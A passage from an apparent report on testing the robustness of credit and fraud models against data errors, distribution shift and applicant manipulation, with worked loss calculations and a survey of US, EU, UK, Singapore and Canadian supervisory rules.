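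For categorical features, however, the proof may imply nothing. If distance is the number of fields changed, and a thief can change only the device type, then ε is 1 and ε/2 allows no change. A detector could catch every false device type, perhaps by comparing it with the customer's past payments, even if no classifier could classify the altered record correctly. The first premise can also fail, since overstating an income may be easier or more useful than understating it.

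*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) describes another case in which detection helps. If an attacker can move an input any distance, but only in a few random directions, a classifier can be robust, but only if it can abstain. This does not contradict Tramèr, because this attacker has no distance limit to halve. The result applies only loosely to loans, because the fields that applicants can change are far from random.

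A guarantee that covers only small changes is also less useful for tabular data than for images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports almost 100% detection of changes within a set distance, but notes that attackers who can make larger changes may evade detection. On a payment record, switching the card type is a large change that may take a thief little effort.

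The second premise is weaker when an attacker has few tries, because a real attacker may never find the change that would evade the detector. Someone who can apply for a loan only twice a year cannot run an attack that needs 275 queries. But a gang with 300 stolen cards gets at least 300 tries, and a transfer attack needs only one. A lender should therefore count tries across linked accounts, devices and addresses, and include transfer attacks in its tests.

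### After an alarm

Refusing every customer the detector flags would be a mistake when most alarms are false. In the payment example, the bank would turn away 105 honest customers for each manipulated payment it stopped.

The bank can hold the payment and ask the customer to confirm it. If each manipulated payment would have cost 500, the 95 correct alarms save 47,500, or about 4.70 for every alarm raised. An automatic request on the customer's phone may cost less than this, but a staff review at 10 per alarm would cost more than it saved. The bank must also account for honest customers who miss the request or abandon the purchase.

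A lender usually has time to verify a doubtful field. If it would refuse the loan at the least favourable value that could be true, it should get evidence directly from an employer, payroll firm or bank, because an applicant who lies on a form may also alter a payslip. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) examines whether lending staff notice such alterations. Referral to staff works best for the few cases that outside records cannot settle, and reviewers need to know which field the detector flagged, since the altered record may look ordinary.

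A detector that looks for unusual records will keep flagging the same honest customers, such as those with irregular incomes or several jobs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, customers who make 500 payments a year will average five false alarms each, but some may have dozens and others none. Banks should therefore measure the false-alarm rate per customer and per group as well as per payment. They can also store the result of each check so that customers do not have to confirm the same unusual but genuine detail every month.

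## Judging robustness evidence before deployment

A lender that has finished testing a credit model still has to decide whether to use it. The usual argument for approval is that the model passed its robustness tests, so its decisions will stay acceptable in use. This argument rests on five premises:

1. The tested changes cover those that will occur in use.
2. The tests were strong enough to find failures.
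3. The measure tracks the harm that matters.
4. The tested system is the one the lender will deploy, including its data feeds, cutoff and human review.
5. The lender will notice any remaining failures in time.

The conclusion depends on all five being true. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. Strong evidence for one can't make up for a gap in the evidence for another. For example, a proof that false job tenures cannot flip a decision doesn't show how the model behaves when the debt feed fails.

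### Whether the tests cover what will happen

No list of tested changes is ever complete, as the Equifax and Zillow cases show, so a lender cannot prove this premise.

A lender can measure how well earlier test plans covered the incidents that followed. For example, it could collect ten incidents from recent years, at its own firm and at others, and compare each with a test plan written before it happened. If four of the ten were not covered, the current plan probably has large gaps too. The plans have to predate the incidents because almost any failure looks foreseeable in hindsight.

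To judge robustness to deliberate manipulation, the lender needs a written threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without one, a robustness claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A usable threat model might assume that applicants can overstate their job tenure by up to 12 months and their income by up to 10%, and can apply twice a year. Each number needs a source, such as a comparison of stated incomes with payslips. If a later audit finds many applicants overstating their tenure by two years, the 12-month assumption was wrong.

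Carlini and colleagues also defend tests with simple distance limits, arguing that a model that fails them will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This argument is less convincing for tabular data, where a failed test can be as misleading as a passed one. In FraudBench, small changes defeated a neural network for online payments only if the attack could also alter fields that customers cannot edit.

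### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester adds realistic errors to 300 randomly chosen applications and none of them causes an unacceptable decision. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a model passes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. A lender with 2,000 applications a day could therefore have 20 failures a day despite a perfect test. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The exact formula for the limit also works at other confidence levels, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this flexibility for small medical trials. At 99% confidence, the limit after 300 trials without a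 failure is about 1.5%.

The trials have to be independent. If the tester took 30 applicants and redrew the errors ten times for each, and failures depend mostly on the applicant, the evidence is little stronger than 30 trials without a failure, which are consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero harm how thoroughly the researchers searched for harm, and how many patients they studied and for how long. These questions apply equally well to models.

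Random trials don't measure how well a model withstands an attacker who searches for weaknesses. Suppose one in 1,000 of the changes an applicant could make would win approval. There is a 74% chance that 300 random draws would all miss those changes, but an applicant who learns of one from a friend needs only a single try. Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a system fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

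Even a test that searches for adversarial inputs can give very different scores depending on how the tester combines the results. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. Their tool scores the model by subtracting the average of three failure percentages from 100, after discounting altered records that are invalid or too far from the original.

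| Attacks used | Average over all attacks | Strongest attack for each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original versions, which ignore the rules for tables | 83 | 73 |
| Versions that respect categories and whole numbers | 65 | 13 |

The same model received scores of 83, which the tool labels "very robust", and 13, which it labels "not robust". The strongest attack changed 89.2% of predictions and another changed none. Including the zero in the average made the model look safer, but a real attacker would not use the average attack. The score of 13 does not apply to credit models, because the tested model had only four inputs and the data were not financial, but averaging would hide a strong attack on credit models too.

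### Checklists and planted failures

Carlini and colleagues also provide the best-known checklist for such tests. Several of its items check the attack instead of the model:

- Success should rise, and never fall, as the attacker is allowed larger changes.
- An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and doubling the number of steps should find nothing new.
- Attacks that use the model's gradients should beat those that see only its outputs, and both should beat random noise.
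- The attacks should differ from each other and from those used in training.

FraudBench's results break the first rule, since giving the attacker more fields to change produced fewer valid flips. The checklist was written mainly for neural networks and images, so some items need adapting, and Dyrmishi and colleagues note that there are still no widely accepted guidelines for tabular data. Under one item, attacks should eventually reach 100% success, but a boosted-tree model may reject an applicant with heavy debts whatever job tenure they claim. Such a model also has no gradients to compute.

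Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item. The checklist is good for finding weak tests, but completing it does not prove that a test was strong.

Planting a known failure in a model gives more direct evidence of whether an attack can find one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) modifies the classifier so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack finds none, it is too weak, and its failure against the real model is little evidence of robustness. A lender could make a copy of its credit model that approves anyone who claims exactly 61 months in their job, then check whether the attack finds that flaw.

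An independent tester is also valuable. Tramèr and colleagues studied the source code of all 13 defences they defeated, looking for likely weaknesses before designing their attacks. A lender that buys a model should therefore ask the supplier to give the tester similar access. If someone new to the system finds a failure within days that the official tests missed, those tests were too weak.

### From ROC AUC to money

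A small fall in a statistical measure can cost a lender more than a large one, which may cost nothing. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them would default. As in the running example, the lender loses 6,000 on a default and earns 1,060 on a good loan. The model sorts applicants into three bands.

| Band | Applicants | Would default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 500 | 20 | Approve |
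| Medium risk | 300 | 30 | Approve |
| High risk | 200 | 50 | Refuse |

The lender makes 800 loans, of which 50 default, for a profit of 750 × 1,060 − 50 × 6,000 = 495,000. Suppose data errors make ten defaulters swap bands with ten good borrowers. The effect depends on which bands they swap.

| | ROC AUC | Defaults among approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.717 | 50 | 495,000 |
| Ten defaulters move from medium to low risk | 0.672 | 50 | 495,000 |
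| Ten defaulters move from high to medium risk | 0.689 | 60 | 424,400 |

The larger fall in ROC AUC costs the lender nothing because it approves both bands anyway, while the smaller fall costs it 70,600 because these defaulters cross the approval cutoff.

Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Financing of Debt Relief*, derives what ROC AUC is worth on average. His subject is mortgage servicers with too little cash to buy every delinquent loan they would like to, but the formula also fits a lender that approves a fixed share of applicants:

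average gain per applicant = R × p × (1 − p) × (ROC AUC − 0.5)

Here p is the share of applicants who would repay, and R is the difference in the lender's result between a repaid loan and a default, which is 7,060 in the example. The formula gives the gain over choosing applicants at random, averaged over all approval shares from 0% to 100%. For 1,000 applicants, each 0.01 of ROC AUC is worth about 6,350, so by the formula the two falls in AUC cost about 28,200 and 17,700. At this lender's actual approval share, the first fall costs nothing and the second costs 70,600.

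The ranking of two models can also reverse when the share of cases a firm can fund changes. Bandyopadhyay compares a score that identifies a few certain successes (ROC AUC 0.70) with one that separates everyone moderately well (0.80). The first is worth two-thirds more than the second if the firm can fund only 7.2% of cases, but the second is worth 2.4 times as much as the first if it can fund 86.2%. Both percentages come from real servicers in June 2020. Such shares can change quickly. In his data, non-bank servicers bought out 40.0% of eligible loans before the pandemic but only 8.3% in March to June 2020.

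Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, found a similar gap between ranking and cost in 46,564 Bitcoin transactions, 9.8% of them illicit. They trained a logistic regression to detect illicit transactions and counted a missed case as ten times as costly as a false alarm. With a random split, ROC AUC was 0.966 and total cost was 2,682. When they trained on earlier transactions and tested on later ones, ROC AUC was still 0.892, but total cost was 5,359. The two test sets may differ in size, so the doubling is approximate.

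The best evidence for this premise is therefore a calculation of profit or cost at the actual cutoff, using real outcomes. The premise is doubtful if that calculation ranks the models or changes differently from the reported measure.

### The December 2025 pipeline

Baviskar's *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (December 2025) tries to measure several kinds of harm by comparing a credit default model's ranking, calibration, expected loss and explanations before and after an attack. The model is a small neural network, and the gradient attacks can move each standardised input by up to 0.05.

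| | Clean | Under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 74.3% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,841 |

Expected loss is the most relevant of these to a lender, but it is calculated from the model's own PDs, so even the direction of its change is unreliable. The attack tries to make every prediction wrong, so it lowers the PDs of people who default and raises those of people who repay. If most borrowers repay, the average PD goes up, which may account for the 5% rise. Real applicants would only try to lower their PDs, which could make the reported loss fall while the true loss rises. In the running example, the applicant with a ratio of 0.32 lowers the calculated expected loss from 911 to 896 by claiming 25 months in the job instead of 24, but the lender makes a loan it should have refused.

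Baviskar measures explanation drift by comparing the SHAP contributions for the clean and attacked versions of each record. Baviskar reports that the two sets become less similar, often before ROC AUC falls much, and suggests using this as an early warning, but gives no figures for the similarity. A lender receives only one version of each application, so it has no clean record to compare with. The measure could be useful in tests before launch, but it would need a different design for live monitoring.

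Adversarial training reduced calibration error under attack from 0.081 to about 0.03. But it raised ROC AUC under attack only from 0.658 to 0.666, recovering about a tenth of the AUC lost to the attack. Baviskar's claim that training recovered a substantial part of the lost performance therefore holds for calibration but not for ranking.

The paper's formula for the best cutoff is also backwards. It divides the cost of a missed default by the sum of the two error costs, so a lender that loses 5.7 times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan would get a cutoff of 85% instead of 15%. The mistake may not have affected the results, because in practice the pipeline tries many cutoffs and picks the one with the lowest cost.

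The design can support the modest conclusion that a lender should report several measures. Its confidence intervals account for variation from sampling test cases, but not from retraining the network. Because the study used one network and an unnamed dataset, it cannot show how much money an attack would cost a lender or how boosted trees would respond.

### Whether the tested system is the deployed one

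Testers usually receive a model file and a clean table, but customers deal with a whole system that includes data feeds, software, cutoffs and staff. The Equifax error was in the code that prepared the inputs, so testing the scoring formulas would not have caught it.

The cutoff can cause failures of its own. Bhatt and Sharma retrained their model for each period on the previous ten and chose the cutoff from the same data. On average, this cost 1.5 times as much as the best cutoff chosen with hindsight, or 1.75 times when a missed case was 25 times as costly as a false alarm. Part of this gap is unavoidable because no firm has hindsight. Updating the cutoff from the latest two to seven periods did not close the gap, and the shortest windows widened it. A lender that plans to update its cutoff should therefore test the updating rule along with the model.

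People often overestimate how many errors human review corrects. If staff correct 80% of the bad approvals they see, but see only 100 of every 800 approvals, they correct 10% of all bad approvals, assuming these are spread evenly. The share may be even lower for manipulated records if reviewers look mainly at cases near the cutoff.

A shadow run gives good evidence of whether the system that was tested matches the one being deployed. For a few weeks, the new system scores live applications without affecting decisions, and the lender runs the same raw applications through the test system. Every score and decision should match, and any unexplained difference means that the tests covered a different system. To test the reviewers, the lender can mix in cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If the code, a data feed, the cutoff or the reviewers' instructions later change,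 the old results are doubtful until the lender repeats the comparison.

### Whether anyone will notice in time

Monitoring, which is often offered as the answer to every remaining doubt, can be very slow. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studies models that predict early repayment of US mortgages, focusing on the calibration slope. The slope is 1 if a one-unit difference in the model's log-odds corresponds to a real one-unit difference. At a slope of 0.9, the model exaggerates the differences between borrowers.

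The usual charts are poor at detecting such a change. For a boosted-tree model that Xu retrained every year, sampling variation and changes in the mix and number of cases reproduced 78% of the monthly variation in ROC AUC between 2004 and 2015 (95% interval 57% to 100%), with no change in the slope. In simulations with 4,000 loans and customary alarm limits, a chart of ROC AUC raised an alarm in almost every run where the slope stayed constant. After Xu adjusted the limits to prevent this, the chart raised an alarm in only about 4% of runs where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55, no more than when nothing changed. Xu's own method detected 99% of these falls, but took a median of 45 months.

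Detection is much faster with a larger loan book. In another simulation, a slope of 0.90 was detectable after a median of 26 months with 2,000 loans, 13 months with 5,000 and 2 months with 50,000. A change in default risk would probably take longer to detect, because lenders learn about defaults later than about repayments.

Before launch, a lender can simulate a plausible deterioration in its own data, measure how long its monitors take to detect it, and multiply that delay by the avoidable loss per month. If the result is more than the lender can afford, it cannot rely on monitoring. The lender also needs a procedure for responding to alarms. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes one for the KS statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of defaulters and repayers. The procedure tests whether a fall in the statistic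 is larger than chance would produce, looks for its source in different parts of the data, and uses reweighting to estimate how much of it a changed mix of borrowers explains. Each step must meet a numerical condition before the analysis continues, so that the lender doesn't rebuild a model because of a chance movement. The evidence for this procedure so far comes from simulations.

### A worked approval decision

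A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications a month for loans of 10,000. It wants to replace its logistic scorecard with boosted trees that approve applicants automatically if their PD is below 15%. The new model sorts applicants into the three bands described earlier. Before anyone sees the results, the head of lending and an independent tester agree on the limits.

| Test | Limit | Result |
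|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit on later loans | At least 480,000, the scorecard's result | 495,000 |
| Good applicants refused because of data errors | At most 3% overall and 5% in any large group | 2% overall, 7% of self-employed |
| Applicants whose decision changes in over 30% of retrained models | At most 5% | 3% |
| Monthly profit if a recession adds 0.5 to all log-odds | At least 200,000 | 293,000 |
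| Monthly loss if every refused applicant who could lie successfully did so | At most 25,000 | 42,300 |
| Loss before staff stop a failed debt feed | At most 10,000 | 4,700 |
| Avoidable loss before the lender notices a severe recession | At most 500,000 | 693,000 |

The estimated loss from applicants' lies comes from a search over reported income and job tenure, within the limits of the threat model. The search found that 60 of the 200 refused applicants could get approved by misreporting them. A quarter of borrowers in this band default, so each such loan loses 705 on average. The search also found the approval route that the tester had planted in a copy of the model, and running the search for twice as long found no further cases.

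If the debt feed fails and stores zeros, the model approves all 200 high-risk applicants, which costs 141,000 a month, or about 4,700 a day. The batch checks caught this fault within a day.

The last test adds 1.0 to all log-odds. The medium-risk band then loses about 578 per loan, or 173,000 a month, which the lender could avoid by ending loans to that band. The lender's monitoring uses the first three payments and takes another month to report, so the loss continues for four months.

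The model fails three tests, so the lender cannot deploy it as it stands. Rejecting it would leave the old scorecard in use, which has to take the same tests for a fair comparison. Suppose the scorecard loses even more to false statements and reacts no faster to a recession. Rejection would then avoid none of these problems, so the lender looks for restrictions that would bring the new model within its limits:

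- An electronic payroll check for the 180 approvals a month that depend on an unverified claim, at 15 each. Only 12 refused applicants could then still lie successfully, for a loss of about 8,500.
- Staff review for self-employed applicants just above the cutoff, about 40 a month at 50 each. In a new test, wrong refusals in this group fall to 4%.
- Monitoring based on the first missed payment, which halves the reaction time to two months and the avoidable loss to about 347,000.

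The checks and reviews cost 4,700 a month and leave a profit of about 490,000, which is still more than the scorecard earns. The lender should deploy the new model with these restrictions for one year, or until something in the system changes. If the restrictions had cost more than 15,000 a month, the model would have earned less than the scorecard, and the lender would have had to reject it or find cheaper restrictions.

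If the limits had not been fixed in advance, somebody would probably have argued that 42,300 was close enough to 25,000. The lender also has to retest its corrections on fresh records, because if it tries enough corrections on the same data, one will pass by chance.

### Accuracy, fairness and the case for a simpler model

Adversarial training can reduce performance on clean data. The loss was almost nothing for the larger models that Niewzwaag and colleagues tested, and 4% to 7% for Feedzai's fraud models. Carlini and colleagues note that when attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

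Suppose adversarial training would lower the invented lender's monthly profit by 10,000 and, if everyone who could lie did, reduce the loss from lies by 22,300. It would pay only if more than 45% of them lied. The payroll check costs 2,700 and would prevent a loss of about 33,800 if they all lied, so it pays if more than 8% do. Verifying a field is often cheaper than making the model less sensitive to it, provided that a reliable outside record exists.

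Measures that make a model more robust can also harm some applicants more than others. Ignoring everything applicants state about themselves could protect a lender, but it would hurt people with short credit files most, because their stated income may be the best evidence they have. Lowering the cutoff to allow for lies means refusing honest applicants near it, and payroll checks are harder for people who have several jobs or aren't on a payroll. An average over all applicants would hide these effects, so the lender needs limits for each large group, like those for wrong refusals in the worked decision. Baviskar reports that gaps between groups widened under attack, but gives no figures.

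A simpler model is worth considering when the complex one is only slightly better. In the worked decision, the new model's lead of 15,000 amounts to about two fewer defaults per 1,000 applicants. A test on 1,000 past applicants could not reliably detect such a small difference, but one on 50,000 probably could. The lead may also disappear in use. In Bhatt and Sharma's study, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.978 with a random split, against 0.769 for logistic regression. On later transactions, with a missed case counted as 25 times as costly as a false alarm, the two models' total costs were 7,521 and 7,579.

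Simple models are also easier to certify than large sets of trees, but they are not automatically robust. The example model adds 0.02 to the log-odds for every month claimed, even when the claim is implausible, and anyone who learns this can work out how much to claim. The lender therefore has to attack the simple model as thoroughly as the complex one. If both pass and the difference in profit is within the margin of error, the simple model is the better choice because staff can recheck it quickly after every change.

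## What laws and supervisors ask of robustness evidence

The lender in the worked decision chose its own tests and limits, but real lenders also answer to supervisors. The relevant texts range from non-binding US guidance to a European law with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Most cover poor data and changing conditions in some form, but few mention deliberate manipulation.

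### The US guidance of April 2026

US supervisors use the term "model risk" for the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a wrong or misused model. Their main guidance on it, SR 11-7, dated from 2011. Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026: the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve calls the new text SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it with Bulletin 2026-13.

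According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), testing may include out-of-time tests, comparisons of alternative assumptions, and a critical assessment of data quality. Banks should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitor whether it still performs as expected when clients, products or market conditions change. These practices also apply to models banks buy, even if the supplier withholds the code.

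The guidance covers faulty data and distribution shift in general terms. It does not mention adversarial testing or use the words "robustness", "sensitivity" or "stress test". A bank could follow all of it without checking whether applicants can reverse a refusal by misstating how long they have held their job. The guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. These experts could run an adversarial test, but the bank decides whether they do.

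The 2011 guidance, which the FDIC adopted in 2017, was more specific. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes testing as including "demonstrating that the model is robust and stable". Developers were to try extreme input values to find the model's limits, and to test it in scenarios "outside the range of ordinary expectations". The old text did not mention adversarial inputs, but a supervisor could more easily have used it to ask for a reverse test or a severe recession scenario.

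Another change affects faults like the Equifax error of 2022. The old text counted the component that delivers data to a model as part of the model, and recommended testing the information systems around the model. The new definition covers complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories, and excludes deterministic software without such a theory. Code that calculates an account's age from today's date is software of this kind, so it probably falls outside the definition. A bank should still check the resulting figures, because the guidance covers data quality.

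The new text also defines model risk more narrowly, as the potential for adverse "financial" consequences. In the worked decision, the model at first refused 7% of good self-employed applicants because of data errors. Those refusals cost the lender little, so a bank that tests only for its own losses might not notice them.

### How much force the US guidance has

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The FDIC's earlier version had a threshold of $1 billion.

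Even for the largest banks, failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Supervisors would not criticize a bank just for omitting an out-of-time test, but they could act if the omission contributed to unsafe lending.

Further changes in August 2026 made examiners less likely to criticize banks. The OCC and FDIC told examiners to focus on material financial risks and limited how far back they can look, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The agencies contrasted these risks with concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Examiners could easily see a missing robustness test as a documentation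 problem until it leads to a loss. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged the agencies to scrap these limits because they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, one of four rescinded documents listed in its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The same bulletin announced that the agencies would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

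Lenders still have legal duties that do not depend on this guidance. Regulation B, a federal rule against discrimination in lending, lets a lender use an applicant's age directly in a credit score only if the scoring system is statistically sound and the lender revalidates it periodically. The penalty against Equifax rested on a general ban on unfair practices and on credit-reporting law. Neither specifies a robustness test, but good test records would help a firm defend itself.

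### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. It therefore applies when a lender uses BERT, which is not a generative model, to turn loan descriptions into a risk score, but not when a lender gives the same descriptions to a chatbot-style model. Yet borrowers could manipulate either system by rewording their text.

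On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework for examining these systems, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026; Bulletin 2026-54). Following an executive order, "super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for artificial intelligence. It does not mean that a system is more capable than people. In principle the term includes even a boosted-tree credit model, but the OCC notes that the April guidance covers such models and that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems.

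The framework has 16 components, one of which is testing. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary. Other components also bear on robustness:

- Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance.
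- For more consequential or autonomous systems, a bank may test how it would detect, contain and recover from a failure.
- A bank may treat an agent's permissions and access to tools as part of what an attacker could exploit.

An agent's power to act can affect its risk more than its sophistication does. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. On this view, the trading agent that Wang and Saxena misled with false news would be high-risk because it could trade, even though it ran on an inexpensive model.

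Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the framework is a resource for examiners and that banks do not have to use it to assess themselves. The framework sets no expectations for banks, but Morrison Foerster regards it as a useful indication of what examiners may consider. A bank that prepares answers to the framework's points is likely to have an easier examination, so the framework may still influence banks.

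### The state examiners' guide

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). On 16 September 2026, their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The guide covers state-licensed nonbank firms as well as state-chartered banks, according to the group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service.

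The guide fills two gaps in the April federal guidance. It includes generative AI, as PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes. It also covers many small banks and nonbank lenders that the federal guidance largely leaves to their own judgment.

The practical effect will depend on how individual states use it. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine examinations and setting expectations for how banks document their use of it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). Documentation is easier to check than robustness. An examiner can confirm in an hour that a lender has a list of its models, but would need far longer to judge the quality of the lender's attack test.

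### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most explicit of these texts. It classifies AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The classification excludes systems for detecting financial fraud and does not cover company lending or trading models. Most of the attacks on payments, accounts and order books described earlier therefore target models that Article 15 does not cover.

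For credit scoring, the article covers all three sources of change to some extent. Developers must make systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and may use backup or fail-safe plans to do so. Accuracy and robustness must also stay consistent over time, so a model that works only in its launch year would not be good enough. The cybersecurity paragraph requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples and attempts to tamper with training data.

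It is less clear whether ordinary lies on an application form count as attacks. The article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, which fits a false claim of 25 months in a job instead of 24, made to get below the cutoff. But it also refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and applicants are authorised to fill in the form. A lender would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading, because false claims lose it money under either one.

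The duty falls on the provider, the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or uses it under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is the provider, while a bank that buys one has lighter duties. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside certifier, although supervisors can check the work later. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The lender in the worked decision did this by fixing its limits before anyone saw the results.

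These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and most other high-risk uses. They will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. This gives lenders a reason to keep using old models, although an old model that nobody has attacked may be less robust than its replacement.

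The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Article 15 does not specify how many decisions may change under an attack or how large an attack to consider. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply such details, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, not robustness. A useful robustness standard would have to avoid the unachievable international definition that Tamponi and colleagues criticised.

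If European banks use their own probability-of-default (PD) models to calculate how much capital they need, EU capital rules require them to monitor the models' performance and stability regularly and to compare predictions with outcomes. These rules predate the AI Act and do not mention adversarial examples.

### The United Kingdom, Singapore and Canada

The UK text describes robustness testing most concretely, although it does not use adversarial machine-learning terms. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital. Under the principles, developers should test a model on past data from varied economic conditions, then on plausible future scenarios. They should also use sensitivity analysis to find the point at which performance becomes unacceptable, which is close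 to a reverse test. The principles are supervisory expectations, so a breach is not automatically illegal, but the regulator can hold senior managers to account for how their bank applies them.

In December 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a paper on AI model risk based on a review of selected banks. The paper describes good practices, which are not mandatory, including testing how sensitive a model is to its inputs and how stable it is over time. In November 2025, the authority proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions.

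Canada's bank supervisor has revised its *Guideline E-23* on model risk, and the revision takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions and explicitly includes AI models. Institutions should validate these models before use and monitor them for deterioration. The guideline sets principles and leaves the choice of tests largely to the institution.

### Principles or prescribed tests

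None of these texts requires a specific robustness test with a pass mark. One argument against such a test is that flip rates depend on how many applicants are near the cutoff, so a uniform limit could pass a model at one lender and fail the same model at another.

A fixed official attack would also go out of date, as the early gradient attack CPGD did once Simonetto and colleagues built stronger ones. Developers would have an incentive to train their models against the official attack, and that training may give no protection against a new one.

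Detailed requirements can be expensive for small banks too. Industry feedback and OCC comments suggested that supervisors had applied the 2011 guidance more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). Harker argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to ensure AI systems operate safely.

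The argument for prescribing tests is that a bank choosing its own can pick an easy one. Under the April guidance, a bank could run no attack at all, or report an average over weak attacks, which made a fragile model look very robust in the test by Silva and colleagues. Vague principles also make things harder for banks that want to comply. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had left agentic AI out of their guidance.

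The best compromise is probably to prescribe what banks report and let them choose the tests. A bank would have to state which changes to the data it tested and how it chose their size, and report its model's performance on clean data and under the strongest attack it found. It could still choose attacks that suit its model, but a supervisor could see if it had assumed that applicants never overstate their income. Supervisors could also compare assumptions across banks and ask about the outliers. This would cost small banks less than a fixed set of tests, although examiners would need enough expertise to recognise a weak attack.

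### One file for every supervisor

A bank that operates in several countries does not need a separate set of tests for each country, because the tests in the worked decision would cover most of what the main texts mention.

| Evidence | US guidance (SR 26-2) | EU AI Act | UK principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on later loans | Out-of-time tests, outcomes analysis | Accuracy, stated in the instructions for use | Tests on past data |
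| Data errors and a failed debt feed | Data quality | Resilience to errors and faults | Sensitivity analysis |
| A recession that raises default risk | Monitoring of changed conditions | Consistent performance over time | Future scenarios |
| A search for false claims that win approval | Not mentioned | Adversarial examples | Not mentioned |
| Time until staff notice a failure | Ongoing monitoring | Monitoring after launch | Ongoing monitoring |

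The file should give the reasons for each limit and the date the bank set it, since a limit chosen after the bank saw the results would not satisfy the AI Act. It should also identify the exact version of the model, the cutoff and the data feeds. An examiner could then check the five premises behind the bank's decision to deploy, whichever country's rules apply.

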